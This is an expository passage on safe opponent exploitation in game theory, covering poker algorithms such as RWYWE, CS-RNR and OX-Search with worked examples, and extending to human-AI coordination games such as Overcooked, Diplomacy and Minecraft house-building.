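In poker, the player sees how the opponent played one hand, but the average payoff of the player's strategy also depends on how the opponent would have played every other hand. When the opponent's cards are revealed at the end, the algorithms assume that the opponent would have played perfectly in every situation except the one observed. They therefore credit the player with the smallest gain from the opponent's mistakes that is consistent with the observed play.

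Kuhn poker, a miniature game with a three-card deck of jack, queen and king, makes the calculation easy to follow. Each player puts one chip in the pot, receives one card and can bet or call one more chip. When both players play perfectly, the first loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, because the second sees the first player's action before choosing.

Suppose the first player uses an equilibrium strategy that always bets the king and never opens with a bet on the queen. The opponent calls with the jack, which cannot win, and loses one more chip than by folding. The king meets the jack in one deal out of six, so the player adds 1/6 of a chip to the account after seeing this call. An opponent who always makes the call gives away an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand. But the player sees the mistake in only one hand out of six, so the account grows by an average of 1/36 of a chip per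 hand. The player keeps the guarantee but exploits the opponent more slowly than the opponent's play would justify.

A fold usually leaves the opponent's card hidden, so a safe account can credit only the smallest amount that any card the opponent might have held would justify. If the first player bluffs with the jack and the opponent folds, the opponent may have had the queen. Folding the queen is as good as calling with it against this strategy, so the account gains nothing, even if the opponent actually folded the king.

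### Results in Kuhn poker

Jeary and Turrini tested close variants of the three algorithms in a six-card version of Kuhn poker, with stakes in pounds. They used the same four kinds of opponent as Ganzfried and Sandholm. The "random" opponent chose every action with equal probability. The "sophisticated" one stayed close to equilibrium, and the "equilibrium" one played almost perfectly. The "dynamic" one played at random for the first 100 hands of each match, then switched to a best response to the program for the remaining 900. The program always acted first, which is a disadvantage. The table gives the program's average result in pence per hand over 40,000 matches of 1,000 hands, when it started from a near-equilibrium strategy.

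| Method | Random | Sophisticated | Dynamic | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting strategy throughout | 14.1 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −6.1 |
| Version of BEFFE | 17.2 | −3.7 | −4.2 | −6.1 |
| Version of BEFEWP | 20.2 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −6.1 |
| Version of RWYWE | 27.0 | −3.6 | −3.5 | −6.1 |

The version of RWYWE nearly doubled the winnings from the random opponent, and it beat the fixed strategy's results even against the dynamic opponent, which is more ruthless than any real player could be. The version of BEFFE did slightly worse than the fixed strategy against the dynamic opponent. It saved the gifts from the first 100 hands and risked them at the end, when the opponent was ready to punish it. Gains against the sophisticated opponent were tiny because it made only small mistakes. These are very small games, and the random opponent plays far worse than most people would, so the table is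 better evidence of how the methods rank than of how much they would win against humans.

### What counts as safe

The guarantee so far is an expected payoff of at least the value of the game, and a player needs an exact equilibrium strategy to secure it. Nobody has one for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points. Programs solve a simplified game and translate the solution back to the full game, and the translated strategy is always somewhat exploitable.

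Jeary and Turrini's answer is to measure the account against what the starting strategy itself guarantees. If that strategy is s<sub>0</sub>, the new floor is

v′ = min over t of u(s<sub>0</sub>, t)

and v′ replaces v wherever it appears in the rules for k. They call the result prime-safety and proved that a program following it can expect a total of at least T × v′ over T rounds. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* likewise sets its floor by the worst case of the program's precomputed strategy, or blueprint.

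Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, start from the same worst case but do not track what the player has gained from the opponent's mistakes. Their condition, adaptation safety, is that an exploiting strategy must be no more exploitable than the blueprint, the strategy the player would have used without trying to exploit anyone. If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, this is equivalent to the traditional definition of safety.

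They illustrate the idea with a rock-paper-scissors player whose blueprint is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. Its exploitability is 1/4, and it loses 1/4 a round to an opponent who always throws scissors. A strategy of 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors is just as exploitable but wins 1/4 a round against this opponent. The best strategy with that exploitability throws 58% rock, 8% paper and 33% scissors, and wins 1/2 a round.

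If the player's model correctly predicts scissors from the start, the three floors lead to different results:

| Floor | Average gain in round 1 | Average gain in each later round |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the game | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case of the blueprint, with an account (prime-safety) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Exploitability no higher than the blueprint's (adaptation safety) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the floor is the value of the game, the player must replace the flawed blueprint with uniform play and can never deviate from that, since this game has no gifts. Under prime-safety, the floor is −0.25 and the player earns 0.5 in the first round, which leaves a surplus of 0.75. That is enough to let the player throw rock every time from round 2 onwards. Adaptation safety never lets the player risk past gains, but it protects every round, like the certificates Li and Huang compute before play.

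Under both of the newer definitions, a player with a worse blueprint is allowed to take bigger risks. In Jeary and Turrini's results, the roughest six-card strategy, adapted from a solution for three cards, guaranteed only −9.8 pence a hand, compared with −6.1 for the near-equilibrium strategy. With their version of RWYWE, the rough strategy won more from the random opponent than the better one did, 48.1 pence a hand against 27.0, because its lower guarantee let the amount it could risk grow faster. Against the dynamic opponent, the rough strategy lost 4.7 pence a hand and the better one lost 3.5. A program that is "safe" in this sense is guaranteed only to do no worse than its blueprint, so the guarantee is weak if the blueprint is poor.

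Equally exploitable strategies can also differ in how dangerous they are to play. A flaw that an opponent can exploit only with one intricate reply may never lead to a loss in practice, while "always paper" is easy to exploit once someone notices it. All three definitions measure the loss to a perfect opponent, not how likely a human is to find the right reply.

### Exploiting while searching

A program that keeps an account of its gains from the opponent's mistakes still has to compute a new response to the whole game after every hand. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with a method called Safe Exploitation Search. The program computes a blueprint strategy once, then refines it only for the part of the game it has reached.

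At that point, the program estimates which hands the opponent is likely to hold, given how the opponent has played so far. For each possible hand, it calculates how much a new strategy would reduce what a perfect opponent could earn from there, compared with the blueprint. It then maximizes

α × (average improvement over the estimated hands) + (1 − α) × (improvement against the worst hand)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the level of exploitation. The formula resembles the restricted Nash response, with α in the place of p. The difference is that the program uses the model only to guess what the opponent holds and assumes perfect play for the rest of the hand.

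Liu and colleagues proved a limit on the added exploitability. It is proportional to

2 / [1 − (2τ + 1)α]

where τ is the largest proportional difference between how often the model expects a hand and how often an equilibrium player would hold it. With no exploitation, the expression equals 2. At α = 0.3, it rises to 5 if τ is 0.5 and to 20 if τ is 1, and the guarantee disappears altogether soon after that. The limit is therefore loosest against the opponents who look least like equilibrium players, who are also the ones most worth exploiting.

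The method was tested against slightly scrambled versions of an equilibrium player, with a small error in the model. At α = 0.3, it won about a fifth more than the blueprint refined without exploitation and was marginally less exploitable. At α = 1, its exploitability nearly doubled and its winnings fell by a third. Liu and colleagues compared this with a version that also trusted the model's predictions of the opponent's later actions. At full exploitation, that version became more than thirty times as exploitable and went from winning about 5 on average to losing 89. A wrong estimate of what an opponent holds evidently does less damage than a wrong prediction of everything they will do next.

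Ge and colleagues object that Safe Exploitation Search can still produce a strategy that is more exploitable than the blueprint or earns less, and that somebody has to choose α. Their method, OX-Search, turns the safety term into a strict condition. It maximizes the average improvement over the estimated hands, but rejects any strategy that would let a perfect opponent do better with even one hand than against the blueprint. The resulting strategy is never more exploitable than the blueprint, however wrong the estimate is.

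In tests on Leduc hold'em and Flop hold'em, a larger game, OX-Search was less exploitable than the blueprint, and errors in its model of the opponent made little difference. It won about as much as Safe Exploitation Search in Leduc hold'em and more in Flop hold'em, and it also did better when the opponent changed strategy after the program had built its model. A search-based version of the restricted Nash response won more than OX-Search in Leduc hold'em when the model was nearly right, but quickly fell behind as errors grew. OX-Search won less when the model was nearly right because it does not use predictions about the opponent's later actions, so it cannot plan to profit from mistakes the opponent has yet to make.

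## How much evidence of error is enough

A loss limit protects a player from a wrong opponent model, but the player still needs a useful one. Against a stranger, the player has to build that model from the opponent's moves during the match, and an odd run of moves may reflect luck, a real weakness or a trap. Acting on such a run too early means trying to exploit mistakes that the opponent doesn't make, but the match may be over before the player is certain.

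Li and Huang designed CS-RNR ("confidence-scheduled restricted responses") to decide how much evidence of error is enough. It uses statistics to choose which errors to treat as real and a separate calculation to choose how much to risk by acting on them.

### Evidence that survives constant checking

An ordinary 95% confidence interval misses the true value 5% of the time if a statistician computes it once, after a number of observations chosen in advance. A program that recomputes it throughout a match, and acts the first time the opponent looks abnormal, has many chances to raise a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced checks raise the risk of at least one false alarm to about 19%, and if the checks never stop, a false alarm is certain.

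Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed intervals that avoid this problem. In a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true value, however often anyone looks. For the frequency of a single action, one of their formulas gives

half-width = 0.85 × √{ [ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)] / n }

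where n is the number of observations and α is the accepted risk that any interval in the series is wrong. With α at 5%, the half-width is 60 percentage points after 10 observations, 20 after 100 and 6.5 after 1,000. These intervals are about twice as wide as ordinary ones.

Li and Huang applied such intervals to Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and two rounds of betting. They sorted the opponent's decisions into 12 kinds of situation, by hand strength and whether the opponent faced a raise. Their program tracks 30 action frequencies across these situations and compares each with an equilibrium player's. It accepts a deviation as real only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The 5% risk is split across the 30 tests, so the chance of even one false alarm in a match is at most 5%, provided the opponent's strategy is fixed and the program's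 estimates of hidden cards are sound.

### From a confirmed error to a strategy

Suppose an equilibrium player would fold 30% of the time in some situation, and the opponent has folded 70 times out of 100. With the risk split across 30 tests, the interval for the opponent's folding rate runs from 47% to 93%. Its lower end is above 40%, so the program classifies this opponent as folding too much.

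The model then has the opponent folding 47% of the time, not 70%. It always uses the end of the interval nearest to equilibrium, and it defaults to equilibrium play wherever the program has confirmed nothing. The model therefore tends to understate the opponent's errors, which costs the program some profit but makes the program less likely to try to exploit an error the opponent isn't making.

The program uses this model to compute a restricted Nash response. It starts with p at 0 and can raise it in steps to 0.9. It can do this at six checkpoints in an 800-hand match, by at most two steps each time. Before playing a new strategy, it calculates how much a perfect opponent would win against it, a figure Li and Huang call a certificate, and rejects the strategy if that figure exceeds the budget. The calculation doesn't use the opponent model, so the limit holds even if the model is wrong. In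 Leduc hold'em, the check takes about 3 milliseconds, while computing the response takes 6.6 seconds.

The budget applies to each hand, regardless of what the opponent has already given away in gifts. The program can therefore act before it has built up any surplus, but the guarantee is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's. With a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, a perfect opponent could win up to 120 chips over 800 hands.

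### Results in three small games

Li and Huang tested the method against 24 scripted opponents in 800-hand matches of Leduc hold'em. Twelve played perfectly apart from one or two gross blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The other twelve had slight biases spread across all their decisions.

CS-RNR was compared with an all-or-nothing rule, which plays the equilibrium strategy until it detects a possible weakness, then tries to exploit that weakness on a tenth of hands. If the winnings from those trials prove that the weakness is profitable, the rule switches to a full best response. By the last fifth of the match, CS-RNR was gaining an average of 0.209 chips a hand, 6.2 times the all-or-nothing rule's 0.034. The rule lost money against three opponents because it kept losing chips on trials that never established whether the weakness was profitable. No strategy CS-RNR played had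 an exploitability above 0.15.

A player who knew each opponent's strategy from the start would have gained 1.169 chips a hand, and CS-RNR gained less than a fifth of that amount. The gradual schedule added little, since the fixed restricted response from the earlier comparison, with p at 0.5, earned almost as much and also stayed within the budget. The main advantage of CS-RNR is that it checks the limit before play and doesn't rely on a lucky choice of p.

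The ratio was similar in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, where CS-RNR gained 5.8 times as much as the all-or-nothing rule. In a larger version of Leduc hold'em with five card ranks, both gained almost nothing. Li and Huang also audited 36,000 hands across the three games, played against opponents designed to punish the program. The expected loss on every hand stayed within the certificate, apart from a small allowance for rounding in the solver.

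### Opponents who feign weakness

One opponent in the audit made many errors at first. Once the program started to exploit them, the opponent switched to the best response against the program's new strategy. Statistics can't protect the program against such a switch, because the errors were real when the program detected them.

With the budget in force, the program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand to this trick. Without the budget, the program lost an average of 1.25 chips a hand using the same detector, and more than 3 on some hands.

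The budget also limited how much the program lost to an opponent who computed a new best response every time the program changed its strategy. The worst expected loss on a single hand was 0.063 chips, exactly the amount on the certificate. Without the budget, the program lost an average of 1.79 chips.

### Why small errors take so long to confirm

CS-RNR did much worse against scattered errors than against gross blunders. It acted against only two of the twelve opponents with scattered errors in the main test, and the all-or-nothing rule acted against none. In Li and Huang's example, an equilibrium player would choose an action 10% of the time, and the opponent chooses it 28% of the time. Confirming this difference takes around 1,000 observations, but a match of 800 hands provides only 40 to 155 in each kind of situation.

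The table follows from their settings. It assumes that the opponent's observed frequency equals the true one.

| Observations | Half-width of the interval | Lowest frequency the test can confirm as an error, if equilibrium is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 points | 55% |
| 155 | 18 points | 38% |
| 1,000 | 7 points | 27% |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 22% |

Most of the delay comes from the 10-point margin. Confirming a difference of 18 points requires a half-width below 8, which takes about 860 observations. Without the margin, a half-width below 18 would be enough, which takes only about 160. The margin guards against shifts in the measured frequencies that don't come from the opponent's mistakes. Such shifts can occur because the program has to guess at cards it never sees, and because changing its own strategy changes the mix of decisions the opponent faces.

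Longer matches help the program act against more of the opponents with scattered errors. With a smaller margin and a type of interval that becomes tighter on large samples, it acted against one of the twelve in matches of 800 hands, five in matches of 2,400 and seven in matches of 5,000.

Even a large error can go undetected if it occurs only in rare situations. In the five-rank game, Li and Huang tested three opponents whose only blunders came in a rare situation. A player who knew about the blunders could have won at least 1.30 chips a hand. CS-RNR won nothing from these opponents in 800 hands because those hands contained too few examples of the blunders.

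### Folded hands

Poker also hides some of the evidence, because folded cards usually stay face down. Jiaxing Guo's *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* shows that this missing evidence can make a program more confident of the wrong answer as it gathers data.

Suppose a poker program is estimating how often an opponent folds strong hands when facing a final bet. If it counts only the hands in which it saw the opponent's cards, its estimate will be zero, because the opponent shows cards only after calling. A million more hands would narrow the confidence interval around zero without bringing the estimate closer to the true rate.

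Counting every fold, whatever the cards, avoids this bias but loses information. An opponent who folds every weak hand and calls with every strong one may fold as often as an opponent who folds half of each. Betting a middling hand loses money against the first opponent, because only better hands call, but makes money against the second, because some better hands fold. Guo uses the term "public twins" for opponents who look the same in public but require different responses.

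The program can estimate how many strong hands the opponent folded by subtraction. If the opponent should hold a strong hand in 500 of 1,000 cases, and the program sees 300 strong hands among the calls, then the opponent must have folded about 200. This works only if every call leads to a showdown, where the players reveal their cards, so the program may have to depart from its usual play and check or call to the end just to see them. Guo's safety budget also covers these probes.

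In a simplified version of the last two betting rounds of hold'em, Guo gave the program a million hands against an opponent who folded too often on the final round. From public actions alone, the program could guarantee a gain of 0.485 chips a hand over its starting strategy. When it used 80% of the hands for probes, the guaranteed gain rose to 0.692. Against a public twin, public actions allowed no gain, however many hands the program played. A mixture of probes detected that twin in all 100 simulated matches of 3,000 hands, but learning enough to exploit it well took far longer.

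*Game Arena* (2026), a poker tournament for language models, reveals both players' cards after every hand, including folded cards, so that the models can learn about their opponents sooner. Their instructions are to play the equilibrium strategy by default and to deviate only to exploit an opponent's tendencies. Each model plays 20,000 hands against each opponent, for a total of 180,000.

### Opponents who change

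Averaging over a whole match also relies on the opponent keeping to one strategy. In another of Li and Huang's tests, the opponent played the equilibrium strategy for 400 hands and then began making serious errors. The program's counts still included the 400 good hands, and it never left equilibrium play. It lost nothing but missed the chance to exploit the errors.

An opponent who improves is more dangerous. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares the opponent's recent actions with the longer record. If the two differ too much, the program returns to its anchor, a fixed strategy close to equilibrium. It also has a budget that limits how far it can depart from the anchor in total over a session. The budget is never refilled, even after a win.

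The budget is measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the anchor bluffs 20% of the time in some situation, bluffing 30% of the time uses 0.028 units per decision and bluffing 50% uses 0.22. Tripling the departure from the anchor therefore uses about eight times as many units. The program also estimates how much it could gain by saving units for later in the session, so that it doesn't use them all on small early gains. In one test, this let it take 78% of the most valuable opportunities, compared with 63% for a version without this estimate.

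In Leduc hold'em, Hu and colleagues' program gained 0.072 over the anchor against weak opponents and did at most 0.013 worse than the anchor against any opponent. An unrestricted best response gained 0.110 but did up to 0.185 worse. They also tested their program against an opponent who baited it and then switched strategy. It took an average of 12 hands to outperform the anchor again, compared with 22 for OX-Search and 42 for a method based on simple counts.

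The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. If the largest possible win or loss in a session is U and the budget is B, the program's expected result can differ from the anchor's by up to U × √(2B). Even a budget of 0.028, which lets the program bluff 30% of the time instead of 20% at a single decision, allows a difference of up to 24% of U. The guarantee also covers only departure from the anchor, so Hu and colleagues had to measure exploitability separately.

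Twelve hands can be enough even though Li and Huang need 1,000 observations, because the programs are making different decisions. Returning to a safe strategy loses little if the alarm is false, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. Starting to exploit someone can lose a lot if the model of that person is wrong. Hu and colleagues let their program start exploiting on less evidence than CS-RNR requires, but they limit how far it can go.

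### Learned exploiters

Other programs learn when to exploit by practising against many flawed opponents, so they already know something about how people play when they meet a stranger. Suppose one player in five calls 90% of bets in some situation and everyone else calls 60%. If a stranger calls five times out of five, the probability that they are one of the frequent callers rises from 20% to 65%. Without knowing how common such players are, a program could conclude almost nothing from five calls.

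In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program to read the full record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc hold'em, it won 1.10 big blinds a hand from the weak players it had trained against and 1.16 from weak players it had never faced. When the researchers hid the record, its winnings fell by about half. The program also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player. However, many of the weak players were caricatures, including one that folded 95% of the time and another that raised 95% of the time. Only one test opponent changed strategy, a Kuhn poker player that alternated between two styles.

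The opponents in *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) were subtler. Caen and colleagues created them by biasing an equilibrium strategy in various directions, and kept the twelve test opponents out of training. On average, the program earned 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play would have. But nearly two-thirds of the total gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, and the program did worse than equilibrium play against all three of the mildest. Its worst result, 0.171 big blinds a hand below equilibrium play, was against an opponent who called slightly too often, apparently because the program bluffed too much against someone who rarely folded. Learning from a population of opponents doesn't remove the difficulty with small errors, and neither program has a worst-case guarantee that limits its losses.

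*Playing the Player* (Paterson and Sanders, 2025) reports that a third program, Patrick, played 64,267 hands of online poker for money against 7,159 people in early 2023, at the lowest available stakes. Patrick won 13.8 big blinds per hundred hands before the site's fees and 3.7 after fees and rebates. The average player lost 13 after fees.

Patrick faced a new opponent about every nine hands. With several opponents at each table, it would have played a typical one for only a few dozen hands. It used a sound general strategy when it had little data on a player, and simple statistics to sort players into types such as "rock" and "calling station". Its success is therefore better evidence that low-stakes players share exploitable habits than that a program can quickly learn one player's habits. The response that Johanson's group built from a million pooled amateur games also suggests this.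 But nobody ran an equilibrium program at the same tables, so it isn't clear how much of Patrick's profit came from exploitation.

The size of the profit is also uncertain. Results over stretches of 10,000 hands varied by as much as 18 big blinds per hundred hands. Paterson and Sanders put the overall figure's error at about ±2, which looks optimistic. If the six or so stretches ranged over 18 big blinds, the standard error of the average would be nearer 3. The profit before fees would still be clear, but the net profit could be due to luck.

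### Short encounters with people

Most dealings between a person and an AI system are much shorter than a poker match. Ten exchanges can reveal an extreme habit. If sensible people accept a certain kind of offer 60% of the time, a sensible person would accept ten in a row only 0.6% of the time. But if someone's true rate is 70%, even a test planned in advance and checked only once needs about 140 exchanges to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Few people would make the same kind of decision that many times with one system, or make it in the same way throughout.

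Tests with artificial opponents can make the task look easier than it is with people. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) includes a poker task of only 120 hands in which the opponent's style changes four times. An agent has a realistic chance of keeping up because each opponent follows fixed rules with no randomness. A person may act differently in the same situation because of tiredness, distraction or a reason the system can't see.

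A system that has little information about an individual can still use what is known about people in general, as Patrick did. That may justify expecting some errors, but not assuming that a particular person reliably makes a specific error. Noisy rationality also implies that people err more often when little is at stake, so a few slips over small sums are poor evidence that the same person will slip over a large one.

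## Games in which both sides can gain

In two-player poker, an opponent's mistakes cannot take a player who follows an equilibrium strategy below the value of the game. This guarantee fails when the two sides share some interests, because one side's mistake can then hurt both.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate this with two small games in which the AI system moves first and a person replies. In the competitive game, the AI chooses the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and the person's mistake raises its score to 7. In the cooperative game, it chooses the branch that gives both players 8 points if the person replies correctly, but the person again makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

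### Lifting a table

Suppose an AI system and a person can lift a table together. In each cell of the payoff matrix, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is the person's.

| | Person lifts | Person waits |
|---|---|---|
| AI lifts | 10, 10 | −10, 0 |
| AI waits | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria, one in which both sides lift the table and one in which both wait. In each, neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. If the AI lifts while the person waits, the AI loses 10. Waiting is the maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case. It guarantees the AI 0, but the table never moves. In two-player poker, by contrast, the maximin and equilibrium strategies are the same.

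If the person fails to lift with probability e, lifting is worth

10(1 − e) − 10e = 10 − 20e

to the AI, so it pays only when e is below 0.5. At e = 0.1, lifting is worth 8. At e = 0.6 it is worth −2, and an AI that assumed a flawless partner would keep losing. An AI that assumed the worst would give up the 8 points at e = 0.1 and would also leave a willing person to lift alone, at a cost of 10. An accurate estimate of e therefore protects both sides. An estimate that is too pessimistic can also make itself come true, since a person who notices that the AI is waiting does best to wait as well.

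The threshold changes if the AI counts the person's payoff as well as its own. The expected total is 20 − 30e if the AI lifts and −10 + 10e if it waits, so lifting is better when e is below 0.75. If the AI can warn the person that it won't lift, so that both wait, the threshold falls to two-thirds.

### Safe equilibrium

Sam Ganzfried's *Safe Equilibrium* offers a compromise between trusting the other side to play well and preparing for the worst. In its simplest form, the player plays a best response to an opponent who does two things:

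- with probability ε, the opponent does whatever hurts the player most
- otherwise, the opponent plays a best response to the player's strategy

Here ε is a probability, not the loss limit of the poker methods. Ganzfried proved that a safe equilibrium exists for every ε and that finding one is at least as hard as finding an ordinary equilibrium, for which nobody knows a fast general method. The hostile part of the opponent can represent malice, but it can also represent someone who values the outcomes differently or has worked out a different equilibrium.

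In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach a one-lane bridge. If one swerves and the other goes straight, the one who swerves loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve they score 0, and if both go straight they lose 10 each. In one equilibrium each driver swerves 90% of the time, while the maximin strategy is always to swerve. Ganzfried shows that the 90% strategy is still a safe equilibrium strategy when ε, the chance that the other driver is reckless, is at most 0.1. Above that, the driver should always swerve. The threshold is 0.1 because the equilibrium opponent already goes straight 10% of the time.

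His other example is a guard who defends one of three targets. The equilibrium strategy averages −0.96 if the attacker also plays the equilibrium, but it can fall to −3.06 if the attacker doesn't. The maximin strategy averages −0.96 whatever the attacker does, so the guard gains nothing on average by risking the equilibrium strategy. For ε between about 0.31 and 0.57, the safe equilibrium is a third strategy whose worst case is −1.77.

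In the game in the table, lifting is a safe equilibrium strategy as long as ε is at most 0.5, the same threshold as before. Waiting is a safe equilibrium strategy at every ε, so when ε is at most 0.5, the AI can't use the concept to choose between the two. Ganzfried's experiments measured computing time and accuracy on random games and did not involve human players.

### Allowing for small departures

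A partner who makes mistakes is rarely trying to do harm. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) proposes an equilibrium in which each side prepares for the other's worst behaviour within a limited distance of what it expects. If the distance is zero, this is an ordinary equilibrium, and if there is no limit, it becomes maximin play.

In one example, a self-driving car approaches a father and daughter who want to cross the road. In one ordinary equilibrium, the car keeps its speed and the family waits, but if the family crosses anyway, the car loses 50 points and the family loses 100. Under maximin play, the car stops and the family waits, so neither moves. If each side allows for the other to depart from the expected behaviour between 11% and 65% of the time, the only equilibrium is for the car to slow down while the family waits.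 Once 3% of families step out, slowing down gives the car a higher average score than keeping its speed.

This kind of caution can help both sides. In a textbook game, an employee chooses whether to work and an employer chooses whether to inspect. In the ordinary equilibrium, each does so half the time, and the employee averages 5 points and the employer −2.5. If each allows for the other being 10 percentage points less favourable than expected, the employee works 60% of the time, the employer inspects 40% of the time, and their averages rise to 5.4 and −1.4. *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (2026) reports a similar benefit in games where each player reacts to the combined behaviour of all the others. These results are calculated for players who all reason in the same cautious way, which people may not do.

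### The Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety

Neither of these equilibria requires predicting how a particular person will act. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini (2017) start from such a prediction and ask how far to rely on it, a question the restricted Nash response addresses in poker.

A loss limit alone may fail. Suppose the person in the table example could also knock the table over, in which case the AI would lose 10 points whatever it did. The most the AI could guarantee itself would then be −10. It also loses 10 points if it lifts alone, so a limit set relative to that guarantee would permit everything, and the AI would play a best response to its prediction.

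Their method, the Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety (RSRS), has two controls. The player chooses the strategy s that maximizes

w × u(s, p) + (1 − w) × u(s, b(s))

subject to u(s, m) ≥ V − r for every move m the opponent could make.

Here p is the predicted strategy, w is the player's confidence in it, and b(s) is the opponent's best response to the player's strategy s. V is the payoff the player can guarantee, and r is how far below V the player is willing to fall. The name comes from Stackelberg games, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it before replying. Here the player assumes that an opponent who departs from the prediction has worked out s and is pursuing their own interests, even though the player hasn't announced s. In poker such an opponent would be as harmful as possible, but in other games what is best for the opponent may also be good for the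 player.

Damer and Gini show this with a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors in which each move beats two others. A win scores 1 and a loss −1, and both players also gain or lose half a point depending on which two moves they play.

| Player's strategy | Player's average against Rock | Opponent's average with Rock | Player's average against a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move one-fifth of the time (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
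| Spock 60%, Scissors 40% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Spock every time | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With r set high enough to allow any of these strategies, RSRS chooses the mixture when w is below 0.6 and pure Spock when it is above. The mixture gives the opponent a reason to play Rock, so the player earns 0.7 whether the opponent plays as predicted or works out its best response. However, Paper would give the opponent the same payoff as Rock and leave the player with −0.1. Playing Spock slightly less often would break this tie in favor of Rock.

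In the table example with r = 4, the loss limit would let the AI lift at most 40% of the time. A person who expected that would do best to wait, because lifting is worthwhile only if the AI lifts at least half the time. A little caution can therefore end the cooperation altogether, whereas in poker it usually only reduces the gain.

Damer and Gini tested RSRS over matches of 100 rounds. Their program estimated w from the opponent's past moves and adjusted r with the rule from Safe Policy Selection. When the opponent knew the player's strategy and pursued their own interests, RSRS learned this within 10 to 20 rounds. It then did much better than Safe Policy Selection, which earned only its guaranteed minimum. When the opponent only wanted to do damage, RSRS fell back on the maximin strategy.

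The difference was also clear in the Traveller's Dilemma. Two players each name a number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 1 more and the other gets 1 less. Against the self-interested opponent, ordinary best responses and Safe Policy Selection drifted towards naming 1. The methods that assumed the opponent would reply to their strategy did well. A player who reliably names 10 earns at least 8, because the opponent's best replies are 9 and 10.

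RSRS did badly against an opponent that watched for 50 rounds and then turned against it. The early successes had built up a large risk allowance and a firm belief that the opponent was not playing to win. All the opponents were programs, and Damer and Gini didn't prove any guarantee for their method of estimating w.

### What happened when the partners were people

Carroll and colleagues ran the best-known early test with people, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in pots and deliver soup, and both score the same points. One kind of AI cook had trained only with copies of itself, a second only with other AI cooks, and a third with a rough imitation of human players, based on about 16 recorded games per kitchen. Sixty people each played with one kind. The kind trained with imitated humans scored higher than both others in three of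 five kitchens and about as high as the better one in the remaining two.

The AI cooks that trained with each other learned habits that only another such cook would share. Some insisted on going round the kitchen in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the AI waited at the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. An inaccurate model of a partner could also be worse than no model. A planning program did well when it had an exact model of its simulated partner, but it got stuck in loops when the model was slightly off.

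An apparent error may also be a preference. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of Overcooked in which onion soup is the most efficient choice, but one partner only picks up tomatoes. An AI trained only with efficient partners spoiled the tomato soup. The remedy was to include partners with inefficient preferences in its training.

Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, raises the problem of different equilibria on a larger scale. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes a program that learned without human games and played well within its own style, which was very different from the human one. Among players who follow another style, such a program can do badly. A method called piKL addressed this by keeping a program's play close to human play. In its simplest form,

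P(a) is proportional to H(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where H(a) is how often people choose action a in that position, Q(a) is the action's estimated value, and λ sets how strongly human habits count. This is noisy rationality with human frequencies built in. If people choose one move 80% of the time and a second move worth 1 point more only 20% of the time, then at λ = 1 the program chooses the second 40% of the time. At λ = 0.5 it does so 65% of the time.

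With a suitable λ, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation and played much better, according to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then entered two programs trained this way in a 200-game tournament with 62 people (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022). Both had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games. Meta's Cicero, which also negotiated with people in writing, used the same approach later in 2022.

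### AssistanceZero and its eight models of people

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of modelling a fallible partner on a harder task. A person builds a house in Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks, and an AI assistant helps. The assistant can't see the plan, so it has to work out from the person's actions which of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses to build. Each correct action by either of them gives both a point, and each incorrect one takes a point from both.

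The researchers trained assistants with eight different models of the human builder:

- Two models learned to build as efficiently as they could, using the standard learning methods PPO and AlphaZero. The PPO model included some randomness, which made it roughly noisily rational.
- Three imitated human builders, from recordings of people working alone, with an expert helper, or both.
- Three used piKL, which combined each of the imitation models with a search for good moves.

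The table compares the best model of each of the last two kinds with the two efficient builders and with real people. Prediction error is measured on people building alone, and lower is better.

| Model | Prediction error | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, both kinds of recording | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, both kinds of recording | 1.98 | 75% |
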